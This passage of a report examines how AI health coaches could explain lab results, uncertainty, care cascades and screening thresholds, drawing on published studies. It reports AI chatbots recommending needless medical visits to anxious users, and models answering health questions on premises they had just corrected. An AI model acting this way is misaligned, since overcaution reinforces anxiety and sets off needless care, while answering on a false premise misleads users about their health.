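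The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by about 0.55 standard deviations, and the range lowered it by 0.15. The sentence also slightly lowered trust in the people who produced the number, while the range had almost no effect on that. The researchers then ran a version of the study with 1,531 readers on the BBC News website. There, a range made the unemployment rate seem a little less certain but had no measurable effect on trust.

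Readers did not see a number as more uncertain when it followed "estimated" or "around." Doubling or halving the width of a range also made little difference to how uncertain the number seemed, perhaps because readers had nothing to compare it with. A coach that writes "your VO2 max is around 45" therefore conveys no doubt. Given the Apple Watch's error figures, the true value could be anywhere from 39 to 63, and the coach should add that this range covers several fitness levels.

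Kerr and colleagues found much the same with a health figure. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. Saying only that the figure was uncertain could lower trust in both. A second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, suggests that ranges do as little damage to trust in forecasts.

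However, Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered people's general trust in scientists. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups on the benefit of mammograms, in which a range around the estimate confused women with less education and lowered their trust. Women with more education generally wanted to see the range.

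Users may trust a coach less if it admits that the research itself is weak. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, cite two trials in which people who learned that the evidence for a treatment was poor trusted it less and were less willing to use the treatment. But people who were told nothing about the quality of the evidence tended to assume it was good, so a coach that doesn't mention quality can leave users with more trust than the evidence justifies. Losing some trust is reasonable when the evidence is weak, and is a problem only if users also stop listening when the evidence is strong. None of these experiments can show whether that happens, because they didn't follow people who used the same source every day.

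*Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* suggests that visible gaps, such as empty cells in a table of benefits and harms, could make a source more credible. This is plausible, and a coach could try showing such gaps with little effort.

### Certainty ratings in plain sentences

*Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* lists the standard phrases that reviewers use for the four GRADE levels, and *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders* explains what each level means. The last column below gives possible translations. The medicine in the first two is hypothetical.

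| Certainty | What it means | Reviewers' phrase | What a coach could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely close to the estimate | "reduces" | "This medicine lowers the risk of a stroke." |
| Moderate | It is probably close but could be quite different | "probably reduces" | "This medicine probably lowers the risk of a stroke, but new studies could change that." |
| Low | It may be quite different | "may reduce" | "Wearing a glucose sensor might help you eat fewer carbohydrates. Researchers aren't very confident about this." |
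| Very low | It is likely to be quite different | "very uncertain" | "Nobody knows yet whether wearing a glucose sensor makes people more active or less." |

A user also needs to know how big the effect is. *There is life beyond the statistical significance* sets out sentences that combine size and certainty, taken from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews. For example, "probably reduces slightly" means a small effect with moderate certainty.

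The reviewers' phrases seem to work less well on the public than plainer ones do. Holst and colleagues showed adults in the United States and Norway a summary of a real trial of whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. The right conclusion was to be more unsure than sure. These are the shares of readers who reached it when the summary gave no margin of error:

| Description of certainty | United States | Norway |
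|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE phrases | 33% | 42% |
| Plain language | 37% | 53% |

About half of the Norwegian readers and most of the American readers did not understand even the best version. Some groups also rated the plain-language summaries as less helpful, so a company that chose its wording by user ratings might drop the version that people understood best.

Adding a margin of error removed much of the benefit of plain language, because more readers concluded that the evidence was very uncertain. About 73% of those who saw the margin misunderstood it. People may therefore trust a range, as they did in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, without knowing what it means. A coach that gives a range should explain both ends in words. For example, it could write, "People who wear a glucose sensor might walk briskly for up to 30 minutes more each week, or up to 45 minutes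 less."

### Results just outside the normal range

Many people struggle to understand laboratory results, even before they have to consider how strong the evidence is. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* (Lustria, Atrinawati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of people reading their results online. In one study, only 51% of 1,817 US adults recognised that a haemoglobin A1c of 8.4% in a standard table, which is high enough to indicate diabetes, was outside the normal range. In other studies, one patient did not know whether "positive" was good news, and many people assumed that a high level of HDL, the "good" cholesterol, was bad.

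People who do notice an abnormal result may overreact to it. Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results*, showed 1,618 US adults imaginary test results on a number line. Every version marked the normal range. One added coloured categories such as "borderline high," and another added a *harm anchor*, a line further out labelled "Many doctors are not concerned until here." The table gives the share who would have contacted a doctor urgently or gone to hospital.

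| Slightly abnormal result | Normal range only | With categories | With harm anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALT of 80 (anchor at 160) | 55.8% | 58.1% | 34.7% |
| Creatinine of 2.2 (anchor at 3.0) | 56.7% | 53.5% | 35.2% |
| Platelets of 135 (anchor at 100) | 50.0% | 53.3% | 44.2% |

The harm anchor calmed people about ALT and creatinine results but had little effect for platelets, where the normal range is wide and a fairly small drop below it can be serious. It did not make dangerous results seem less urgent. The categories barely helped, which suggests that people mostly read "borderline high" as "high." The experiment did not test disease names, which might alarm people more.

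Harm anchors can also give false reassurance. A creatinine of 2.2 may be familiar to someone with long-standing kidney disease, but a person who thought their kidneys were healthy needs prompt follow-up and could decide to wait after seeing a harm anchor at 3.0. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the right threshold depends on the patient and that doctors disagree about it. A coach should show an anchor only if clinicians have set it for people like the user, and should make clear that users shouldn't ignore a result just because it isn't urgent.

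### Explaining overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis is harder to explain than a false alarm because the test result is correct. In *Use of a decision aid including information on overdetection* (2014), Hersch, Barratt and colleagues tested an explanation of it on 879 Australian women aged 48 to 50, who were nearing the age for routine breast screening. All the women received a *decision aid*, a booklet setting out the likely results of each option. Both versions of the booklet covered deaths prevented and false positives, and the version given to half the women also covered overdiagnosis.

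About three weeks later, 29% of the women who had read about overdiagnosis met the researchers' standard for knowledge, compared with 17% of the others. For a choice to count as informed, a woman's intention also had to match her attitude, and 24% of the overdiagnosis group and 15% of the other group met both conditions. In the overdiagnosis group, 74% intended to have screening, compared with 87% in the other.

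The drop in women's intentions to be screened did not lead to a similar drop in screening. *Informing women about overdetection in breast cancer screening* followed the same women for two years and found that 55.1% of the overdiagnosis group and 56.0% of the comparison group had screening. The difference in knowledge between the groups lasted. An Italian trial, *A dynamic web-based decision aid to improve informed choice*, also found better-informed choices (43.9% compared with 36.9%) and nearly identical attendance (84% and 83%), although fewer than half of the 2,119 women completed the trial.

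*Decision aid on breast cancer screening reduces attendance rate*, a large French trial, found the opposite. Women who received a decision aid with their invitation were less likely to attend. The researchers regard this as a sign that the leaflet informed people as intended. That is possible, but lower attendance alone doesn't show that the women understood more. If a coach explains overdiagnosis, some users will probably decline tests, and the coach should measure whether they understood what they were declining.

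All these women received the explanation before they had a test. Users often already have an abnormal result when they come to a coach, and the same facts could then sound like a reason to ignore it. A coach should raise overdiagnosis before the user orders the panel or scan, where it can.

### Corrections that get lost in the answer

Good wording may still fail if the user can't find it. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,103 health questions from a Reddit forum, each of which a verified clinician responded to by correcting an assumption instead of answering the question as asked. In one of the paper's illustrations, a person whose Oura ring showed a resting heart rate of 20 beats per minute asks about tests for the chest. A clinician would point out that the reading is almost certainly wrong, because someone with that heart rate would be unresponsive.

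The researchers gave 100 of the questions to five models. They checked whether each answer corrected at least one false assumption, and whether it still answered the question as if the assumption were true. In another run, they gave the models a list of the false assumptions in advance.

| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Still answered on it | Still answered on it, given the list |
|---|---|---|---|
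| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |

GPT-5's figures overlap enough that at least 61% of its answers must have done both. In one example, a woman who takes insulin has a red, injured toe and asks how to remove a splinter. She needs to go to the emergency department, but a model may warn her about infection and then give her detailed instructions for removing it.

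Physicians closely examined ten answers in which GPT-5 had made a correction, and in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less. Sambara and colleagues describe such corrections as drowned out by the rest of the answer. Ten answers are too few for a reliable rate, and newer models have replaced GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. But models that had the full list of false assumptions still based their answers on them in at least a third of cases, so better medical knowledge alone is unlikely to solve the problem. The researchers think that training models to be helpful may teach them to answer whatever the user asks.

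For a coach, this suggests putting the correction in the first sentence and leaving out any advice that depends on the mistake. Keeping the answer short also helps, since a 25-word correction is a quarter of a 100-word answer but only 5% of a 500-word one. Ubergizmo's *Google Health Tests Visual Infographics For Medical Results* (2026) includes a post reporting that many Google Health users were frustrated by long, unprompted comments from its coach, and that Google was preparing a way to turn them off.

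Sambara and colleagues did not test whether readers do better with shorter or reordered answers, or measure how often models correct people who are right. A coach trained too hard on this benchmark might dismiss accurate accounts of symptoms, which would be especially dangerous for someone whose doctor has already brushed them off.

### "I'm not sure" from a language model

With an AI coach, it is also uncertain whether the model has understood the evidence. A model is *well calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. But in Samanta and colleagues' coin-flip test, larger models often became too confident. When ChatGPT graded the columnist's heart health, the grades ranged from F to B, and no single grade could have shown the columnist how much they varied.

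It is safer to base words such as "probably" on the rating in the evidence table than on the model's own confidence estimate. Asking the model the same question several times can provide another check. If the answers differ, the coach should not present any of them with confidence, but even matching answers may all be wrong in the same way.

The trust experiments above used news reports and official figures, so it is less clear how users respond when a chatbot admits doubt. Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people were trusted less after saying they didn't know exactly how effective a flu vaccine would be. A coach that says only "I'm not sure" is just as vague, and the user can't tell whether the problem is with the blood test, the research or the software.

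Clinicians in the MedRedFlag conversations often responded to such questions by asking for the missing information or explaining why population figures can't predict one person's future. A coach can do the same by saying, "I can't tell whether your iron is low without a ferritin result. Do you have one?" Participants in *Towards Better Health Conversations* preferred an AI that asked for context, so they would probably have liked this better than a noncommittal answer.

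### Charts and action cards

Some companies and researchers hope to replace long explanations with pictures. In August 2026, Ubergizmo reported that code in the Google Health app referred to an unreleased tool that turns a laboratory report into an infographic. Testers had to be adults without a history of severe health anxiety. That is a sensible precaution for a trial, but if the tool launches, anxious people may be among its keenest users. The tool would also handle only one report at a time, so it could not show whether a marker had changed between reports.

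Graphs can confuse people as easily as text can. In one study that Lustria and colleagues reviewed, at least one feature of a graph of results over time confused 18 of 24 people. In another, people understood results best when the display showed a single, clearly defined goal range. Animation has little support so far (*Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*). A coach would do better with a simple number line, drawn by ordinary software from the actual values so that the model can't misplace a point.

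*Action cards* turn a report into a list of things to do. *Checkup2Action* (Xiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes them from check-up reports, which average 13 pages. Each card covers one issue and gives its priority, the hospital department to visit, a time frame, a short explanation and questions for the doctor. Clinical experts judged 84% of the outputs they evaluated to be fully reasonable and effective.

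The system's safety rules stop it from adding diagnoses or treatment plans of its own. With these rules, it found 52.7% of the issues that physicians had identified, compared with 82.5% without them, but it overstated diagnoses less often. The evaluation counted matches by automatically comparing wording, so the cautious version may have found more than 52.7%. Still, a user who sees a neat set of cards can't tell that anything is missing. The coach should say that the list may be incomplete and link each card to the line of the report it came from.

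Cards may also make a healthy person feel like a patient. The physicians' own versions averaged about six cards per report, but the physicians rated only 1.9% of the issues as high priority and 48% as low. A coach could give full cards to the few findings that need action and one line to each of the others.

### One message, rewritten

The man in the earlier example feels well, but his ALT has risen from 30 to 38, and his laboratory's upper limit is 35. Suppose he asks his coach what to eat to reverse his liver disease, and it replies:

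> Your ALT is HIGH and has risen 27% since March. To support your liver, choose oily fish, leafy greens, nuts and coffee, cut out sugar and alcohol, and try fasting for 16 hours a day. Studies suggest that a liver supplement may also help. High ALT can be a sign of fatty liver disease, hepatitis or cirrhosis, though it doesn't always mean liver disease, and this reading is somewhat uncertain. Consider a full liver panel, an ultrasound and an appointment with a specialist. This is not medical advice.

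Only six of these 90 words correct his mistaken belief that he has liver disease. The rewrite takes eight steps:

1. Move the correction to the start, where he can't miss it.
2. Remove the diet and the fasting plan. They treat a disease that nobody has shown he has, and they would undo the correction.
3. Replace "HIGH" with the distance from the laboratory's limit and from a level that would worry a doctor. The message below borrows the harm anchor of 160 from Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, which a coach's own clinicians would need to approve for people like him.
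4. Replace "risen 27%" and "some uncertainty around this reading" with the amount that ALT normally varies. A number conveys the doubt at less cost to trust.
5. Replace the list of diseases with an honest statement that the result could be an early sign of liver disease. Naming cirrhosis overstates what the test shows, but leaving out disease altogether could lead him to ignore a real problem.
6. Replace "studies suggest" with the strength of the research. Suppose here that the evidence table rates it as very low certainty.
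7. Replace the two tests and the specialist with one step, a date and a warning sign. Suppose that a repeat test is the right choice for him.
8. Delete the disclaimer and ask for the facts that would help explain the result.

The new message reads:

> Your ALT is 38, slightly above your laboratory's upper limit of 35. That doesn't show that you have liver disease, so I'm not suggesting a diet to treat it. I suggest repeating the test in three months and, if it's still above 35, seeing your doctor to find out why. If your skin or the whites of your eyes turn yellow, you need medical help that day. Many doctors don't treat ALT as urgent until about 160 in someone who feels well. Your last result was 30, and a healthy person's ALT can go from 30 to about 41 without any change in their health. But a slightly high result can also be an early sign of liver disease, and we can't tell which from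 this test alone. Nobody knows yet whether liver supplements help people with a result like yours. Do you drink alcohol or take any medicines or supplements? Had you exercised hard in the days before the test? All of these can raise ALT.

This version is longer than the original, but the first two paragraphs contain everything he needs to act on. An app could show those paragraphs and the questions, and keep the rest behind a button. Nobody has tested this text on readers, and Holst and colleagues' results suggest that many would still misunderstand parts of it. A company should therefore ask test readers to explain the message in their own words before sending it to users.

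## Choosing between no action, a repeat test and a doctor

In the rewritten liver message, the coach suggested a repeat test in three months, but the example gave no reason for choosing this over telling the man to do nothing or to see his doctor that week. A coach that always picks the most cautious option will start many needless cascades of follow-up care, but it will miss disease if it always picks the most reassuring one.

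### How a cascade runs and where it can stop

A cascade like Ruth's can start when a worried user books an appointment. The doctor orders more tests to be safe, and each new test has its own chance of an odd result.

For *Precision prevention and the temporal disruption of evidence*, Green, Haase and Spalletta (2025) interviewed Danish general practitioners. One described several patients who had come in after their watches gave a heart-rhythm alarm. The doctor could not start treatment based on a watch alone, so each patient had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The ECGs showed nothing, and a cardiologist then monitored the patients for several days.

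In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings*, Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) surveyed 376 American internists, and 99.4% had experienced a cascade after an incidental finding. At least once a month, about 31% saw cascades that found nothing useful and 15% saw ones that found something important. Most (87%) said a cascade had harmed a patient. They reported psychological harm (68%), treatment burden (65%), financial burden (58%) and physical harm (16%). But 59% had also seen a cascade uncover a cancer. These are shares of doctors, not patients, and they rely on memory, so they can't show how often a given test sets off a cascade.

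Guidelines advise against a routine ECG before cataract surgery because it doesn't make the operation safer. *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2019) used insurance claims to identify 12,408 Medicare patients without known heart disease who had one anyway. Within 90 days, 16% had heart care that the ECG could have prompted. Some would have had it regardless, so the researchers subtracted the rate among 97,775 similar patients who had no ECG. That left 5 to 11 additional events per 100 people, mostly tests. There was about one additional heart diagnosis per 100 people and one additional treatment per 300. The follow-on care cost up to $565 a person, or $35 million a year nationally, compared with $3.3 million for the ECGs themselves.

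Cascades cost much less in healthier people. Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing*, studied 75,275 older Americans who had no symptoms at an annual check-up. A routine ECG led to about six additional events per 100 people and a urine test to about five, while a thyroid test led to none. Follow-on care cost about $10 a person after an ECG and $7 after a urine test. Those sums leave out hospital stays, which explains part of the gap with the cataract study. The cataract patients were also older and had more illnesses.

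Most people who use a health coach are probably more like the check-up group. However, the researchers did not trace cascades from blood counts or metabolic panels, which companies now sell to healthy people, because claims data could not link later care to those tests. Some blood tests do set off expensive cascades. *Low-Value Prostate-Specific Antigen Test for Prostate Cancer Screening* reports $6 of follow-on care for every $1 spent on testing men aged 70 or over. All these figures cover insurers' spending, not what patients paid themselves.

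A coach has the most influence early, when it can advise against ordering a test, explain that an odd result is probably noise, or suggest a cheap check before an expensive one. In the cataract study, additional care peaked within two weeks of the ECG, so the first conversation about a result matters a great deal. A coach can also change what the user asks for at an appointment. A fifth of the surveyed doctors who had investigated their latest incidental finding did so partly because the patient wanted it. Once a specialist who has examined the user recommends a biopsy, the coach can help the user prepare questions but should not overrule the specialist.

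### When a result is worth acting on

Doctors have long had a rule for deciding when a suspicion justifies action. It depends on three quantities, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, define for treatment. For a coach, they would be:

- p, the probability that the person has the condition, given everything known so far
- B, how much better off a person *with* the condition will be if they act than if they don't
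- H, how much worse off a person *without* the condition will be if they act than if they don't

Acting is worthwhile when the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the threshold:

threshold = H ÷ (H + B)

Suppose finding a disease does 20 times as much good as a needless work-up does harm. If the harm (H) is 1, then the benefit (B) is 20, and the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. The table applies these weights to 1,000 people with the same odd result.

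| Chance of disease | Total benefit | Total harm | Investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 people × 20 = 400 | 980 people × 1 = 980 | No |
| 5% | 50 people × 20 = 1,000 | 950 people × 1 = 950 | Yes, barely |
| 10% | 100 people × 20 = 2,000 | 900 people × 1 = 900 | Yes |

Each action requires a different probability of disease to justify it. Measuring blood pressure at home does almost no harm, so a 25-year-old with a watch alert and a 47% chance of hypertension should clearly do it. Even the 9% chance without an alert may justify a measurement. Taking blood-pressure tablets for years requires a higher probability, and nobody should start them because of a watch alert alone.

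*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, adds a second threshold for cases where another test is available. Below the lower threshold, the person needs neither a test nor treatment. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without further testing. A test is worth having only between them, where its result could change the decision. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* points out that the same reasoning can cover referrals.

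Overdiagnosis lowers B, because B is an average over everyone who has the condition, including people it would never have harmed. Suppose that for every ten people with a small tumour, one gains 20 units from having it found and the other nine each lose one unit to needless treatment. B is then (20 − 9) ÷ 10 = 1.1, and the threshold rises from 5% to 48%. If each of the nine loses three units instead, B is negative and looking for the tumour is never worthwhile. A coach that based B only on the patient who benefits would recommend far too many tests.

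Ignoring the harm, H, is just as misleading. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017), in *Rational decision making in medicine*, warn that the rule leads to overtesting because people see most tests as harmless. If H is zero, the threshold is zero and every test seems worth having. They cite an estimate that treating suspected tuberculosis does 36 times as much good as harm, which gives a threshold of 2.7%. Nearly everyone treated at that probability would be free of the disease. When researchers took account of the regret doctors feel over their mistakes, the threshold rose to between 20% and 60%. Either the doctors were far too reluctant to treat, or the simple calculation left out harms they could see.

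The rule also needs adapting when the "disease" is a risk of some future event. A laboratory can measure high cholesterol, for example, but the question is whether a heart attack will follow. Djulbegovic and Hozo's version for such cases compares the person's risk without treatment to a threshold, which is the treatment's risk of harm divided by the share of events it prevents. If a drug seriously harms 1% of people and halves the risk of a heart attack, the threshold is 1% ÷ 0.5, or 2%. This assumes the person considers the harm exactly as bad as the heart attack.

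### Who sets the weights

Weighing weeks of worry against a missed cancer takes judgment, because no measurement can show how much of one equals the other. Patients and doctors don't always agree on such judgments. In *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation*, patients considered a disabling stroke 2.6 times as important as a major bleed outside the skull, while physicians weighed the outcomes differently.

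Patients also differ in how much harm they would accept from treatment. *Low bleeding acceptance is associated with increased death risk* describes patients who said how many major bleeds they would endure to prevent one major stroke. Some would accept fewer than four, and others up to twelve. Djulbegovic and Hozo's formula can account for this by multiplying the threshold by the weight a person gives to the treatment's harm. If a drug causes major bleeds in 1% of people and halves the risk of stroke, the 2% threshold falls to 0.5% for someone who considers a stroke as bad as four bleeds, and to about 0.2% for someone who considers it as bad as twelve.

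A preference can also be based on a misunderstanding. The patients who would accept only a few bleeds later had more strokes and deaths, possibly because they took their medicine less reliably. A coach should therefore explain the likely outcomes before asking what the user prefers.

The company should not set the weights alone, since it may profit from further testing. Leaving them entirely to users isn't ideal either, because most people have never had to compare these outcomes, and other patients also need the appointments. A reasonable compromise is for independent clinicians to set and publish default weights for each finding, which users can then adjust. The coach could ask, for example, "Would you rather check this now, when it will probably be normal, or wait three months and accept a small chance of finding a problem later?" Users should not be able to adjust the advice for an emergency.

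### A procedure for the coach

The threshold rule needs probabilities and weights that a coach will often lack. It can still follow the same reasoning in a fixed order:

1. Check for urgent symptoms. Someone with chest pain or sudden weakness on one side needs emergency care, whatever the wearable shows.
2. Ask whether any result of the next test would change what the person does. If they would eat better and exercise more either way, they can do that without the test.
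3. Prefer the cheapest step that could settle the question, counting risk and worry as well as money. If the marker fluctuates, repeat the same test. If the device may be wrong, use a different method, because a watch can make the same mistake every night.
4. Set a date for any repeat, and decide in advance which result would end the matter. Without a date, an anxious user may test every week and a busy one may never test again.
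5. Give *safety-net advice*, which states which changes should make the person seek care, and how soon.
6. If nothing needs to be done, say so plainly: "You don't need to do anything about this result."

Consumer tests often don't tell buyers what to do after getting the result. *Direct-to-consumer self-tests sold in the UK in 2023* examined 30 tests from shops near a British university, and only seven had this information on the box.

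Good safety-net advice includes a specific change to watch for and a time limit, such as "If your skin turns yellow, get medical help that day." "See a doctor if you're concerned" leaves users to decide what is concerning, which is the question they brought to the coach. A list of fifteen warning signs could frighten people and encourage them to check their bodies constantly, so two or three signs that fit the particular result are probably enough. Users who are told to do nothing also need this advice, in case the coach is wrong.

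### Working through a heart-rhythm alert

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm in which the upper chambers quiver instead of beating properly. Blood can pool there and form clots, which may travel to the brain and cause a stroke. Blood thinners (anticoagulants) prevent many of these strokes but can cause serious bleeding. The rhythm often comes and goes without symptoms, so a watch that checks the pulse all day might find cases that would otherwise be missed.

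MacRumors' *Stanford Medicine Publishes Results of Apple Heart Study* (2019) describes the best-known test of the idea. Of 419,297 Apple Watch users, 2,161 (0.52%) received an irregular-rhythm notification over 117 days, and researchers offered them an ECG patch. Green and colleagues point out that the study had no comparison group. Without one, it could test the watch's accuracy but not whether the alerts made anyone healthier.

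The Danish LOOP trial did compare health outcomes. It enrolled 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 who had risk factors for stroke, and doctors implanted a heart monitor in a quarter of them. Per 1,000 people, the counts in *Opportunistic and systematic screening for atrial fibrillation* work out as follows:

| Outcome per 1,000 people | Implanted monitor | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation diagnosed | 318 | 122 |
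| Started a blood thinner | 296 | 131 |
| Stroke or a clot in another artery | 45 | 56 |

The monitor led to 196 more diagnoses and 165 more prescriptions per 1,000 people, but only 11 fewer strokes or clots, a difference that could be due to chance. Bleeding rose modestly. Green and colleagues suggest that the benefit of continuous monitoring is probably "a costly mirage", a stronger claim than these numbers support. A simple comparison of the two groups is consistent with anything from one more stroke or clot per 1,000 people to more than 20 fewer. Most of the additional diagnoses prevented no stroke during the LOOP trial, but the trial does not show that screening is useless.

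Later trials of other devices also found more atrial fibrillation but didn't clearly show fewer strokes. The American College of Cardiology's *AMALFI* (2025) reports that 2.7% of people given a stick-on ECG patch had a stroke within two and a half years, compared with 2.5% of those who weren't. But the patch group averaged only half a month more on blood thinners, far too little to change the stroke rate much. GUARD-AF, a large American trial, found more diagnoses and no difference in strokes or major bleeding. It stopped early, and its researchers told the American College of Cardiology (2024) that the findings "should not be considered conclusive".

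The Swedish trial STROKESTOP is the main exception. Its participants took brief ECG recordings from time to time, and *Recent-onset atrial fibrillation* reports a 4% reduction in a combined count of deaths, strokes, clots and major bleeds. A pooled analysis of four trials cited in *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* found that screening lowered stroke risk by 9%, with a plausible range of 1% to 16%. At the stroke rate in LOOP's usual-care group, a 9% reduction would mean about five fewer strokes per 1,000 people.

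STROKESTOP may have done better because it used occasional recordings. *Risk-Guided Screening for Atrial Fibrillation Using Electronic Health Records* suggests that these miss short episodes, which have little effect on health. In the patch trial, 55% of the people with newly found atrial fibrillation had it less than 10% of the time, while 33% had it throughout. Constant monitoring will find more brief episodes, which carry a lower risk of stroke, but treating them with blood thinners still causes bleeding. A more accurate watch would not solve this, because the brief episodes are real.

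Only one of these trials used a watch people can buy. *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026) describes EQUAL, a Dutch trial in people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke. After six months, doctors had found atrial fibrillation in 9.6% of those who wore the watch and 2.3% of those who did not. The American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL* (2026) reports that 0.9% of each group had a major cardiac event, but the trial had 437 participants, far too few to show an effect on strokes. Heartline, a study of an Apple Watch programme in more than 34,000 older adults, was due to report in March 2026, according to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*. An evidence table should include its results.

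The European Society of Cardiology supports ECG screening for atrial fibrillation in everyone aged 75 or over, and from 65 in people with other risk factors for stroke. The US Preventive Services Task Force does not, because it sees no compelling evidence that screening improves health. Research presented at the European society's 2026 heart-rhythm congress found that heart failure was common among people whose atrial fibrillation screening had detected (European Society of Cardiology (2026)). That is a good reason to take the diagnosis seriously, but it doesn't show that finding it earlier helps.

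Suppose a 72-year-old woman with high blood pressure feels well and gets an alert. She has no urgent symptoms. A diagnosis could change her treatment, since her age and blood pressure raise her risk of stroke. The cheapest confirming step is an ECG. In the study of home monitors described earlier, doctors confirmed 13% of such alerts in older people with hypertension. That is well above a 5% threshold, and an ECG does so little harm that its own threshold is lower still. If the company's clinicians agreed, her coach could write:

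> Your watch noticed an irregular pulse that could be atrial fibrillation. Only an ECG can confirm it. If your watch can record one, do that now and save it. Please also book a doctor's appointment within two weeks, because at your age and with high blood pressure you might benefit from a medicine that prevents strokes. Ask the doctor how long your episodes last and whether that affects the decision. Don't start taking aspirin in the meantime. Call an ambulance if you faint, have chest pain or struggle to breathe, or if your face droops, an arm goes weak or your speech slurs.

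A healthy 30-year-old man with the same alert has less to gain. Even if an ECG confirmed atrial fibrillation, his risk of stroke would probably be too low to justify a blood thinner. A doctor might still look for a cause, such as an overactive thyroid, so the man should record an ECG if his watch allows it and mention the alert at a routine appointment. The coach should give him the same list of emergency symptoms.

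### "See your doctor" as a default

Ending every answer with "see your doctor" would be simpler for many companies, but it would give nearly everyone the same advice, because nearly all healthy people get at least one odd result on a large blood panel. Users might then learn to ignore it. One Danish doctor told Green and colleagues that worries raised by wearables can divert attention from more important problems. "See your doctor" can also start the cascade that the coach should help prevent, and it doesn't help people who have no doctor.

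Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that over-cautious answers are unethical and dangerous, especially for people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). These people often seek reassurance about very unlikely dangers, and therapy aims to break that habit. An answer that treats a remote risk as real can strengthen the habit. Guo and colleagues also expect physical harm, such as skin damaged by excessive washing, needless tests, and a fear of infection that keeps people away from clinics. They also object on moral grounds that a company that makes its answers cautious mainly to protect itself is using anxious people as a means to its own ends.

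To illustrate the problem, researchers put 21 questions to the public versions of three chatbots in August 2025. Two of them had experienced OCD and based the questions on their own worries. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended an unnecessary medical visit in 52% of its answers, GPT-5 in 19%, and a Qwen model in none. One question came from someone who had walked past a dog, wasn't sure whether it had touched them, and was afraid of rabies. Gemini advised them to contact medical authorities immediately.

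This is weak evidence that the problem is common. One of the people who wrote the questions also labelled the answers, no clinician took part, and a second person checked only ten answers. Newer models have since replaced all three that the researchers tested. The researchers did not look for answers that were too relaxed or measure whether any answer made anyone more anxious. They cite a study in which people with high health anxiety felt worse after checking symptoms online, while people with low anxiety felt relieved.

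The best reply is that a coach cannot examine anyone. It can't press on a painful abdomen or notice that someone looks grey, and it has only the information that the user and the sensors provide. Anxious people also fall ill, and omissions caused most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' study of specialist referrals. Guo and colleagues answer a related objection, that caution does less harm overall when millions of people ask. They argue that a good model can recognise an anxious question and respond to it without becoming careless with everyone else, and they accept some excess caution as a temporary compromise while models remain limited.

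A coach's inability to examine people is a good reason to refer someone only when an examination could change the answer. Another of the 21 questions came from someone whose chest pain doctors had judged harmless more than 20 times, and who had been advised to stop seeking reassurance. Gemini told them to see a provider if they were worried. Unless the pain had changed, another visit was unlikely to help. Before recommending a doctor, a coach should be able to say what the doctor could check. If it can't, it probably has no reason to refer the person.

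A coach that labels a user anxious may discount a real symptom. An anxious tone should change how the coach explains its advice, but not how urgent it rates the problem.

### Leaving a trivial abnormality unmentioned

If a healthy person's blood panel shows three odd results that clinicians consider trivial, the coach could leave them out of its summary.

The argument from autonomy is that the results belong to the user, who may weigh the risks differently from clinicians. The coach's filter will sometimes be wrong, and users can't correct a mistake they can't see. A result that seems trivial may later be useful as a baseline, or matter to a doctor who knows more of the user's history. Users can also usually open the full laboratory report, and if they find that the coach left out part of it, they may stop trusting what it does tell them.

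The argument from harm against reporting a result that needs no action is that the user can't unlearn it. The result offers them little except a reason to worry and perhaps to ask for more tests. Doctors leave out such findings every day. Few of them, for example, list every harmless variation in a normal ECG.

If a user asks whether anything was abnormal, the coach has to answer truthfully, because leaving something out would deceive them. But it has no duty to send a notification about a trivial result. When it summarises a report, it can mention such results briefly without causing undue concern: "Three results are slightly outside their ranges, and none of them needs any action. Tap here to see them."

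The coach can also ask users what they want to know. It should ask before the blood test, because asking after an abnormal result would reveal that something was found. Someone might choose to see everything, only results that need action, or everything except certain subjects, such as a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. People are not always good at predicting how they will feel, so the coach should give an example of each choice and let them change their minds.

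Clinicians, not the model, should decide what counts as trivial for different kinds of people. A slightly low haemoglobin may mean little in a pregnant woman but could be the first sign of bowel cancer in a 70-year-old man. Users should not be able to switch off warnings about results that need urgent treatment.

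## Explaining incidental findings on scans

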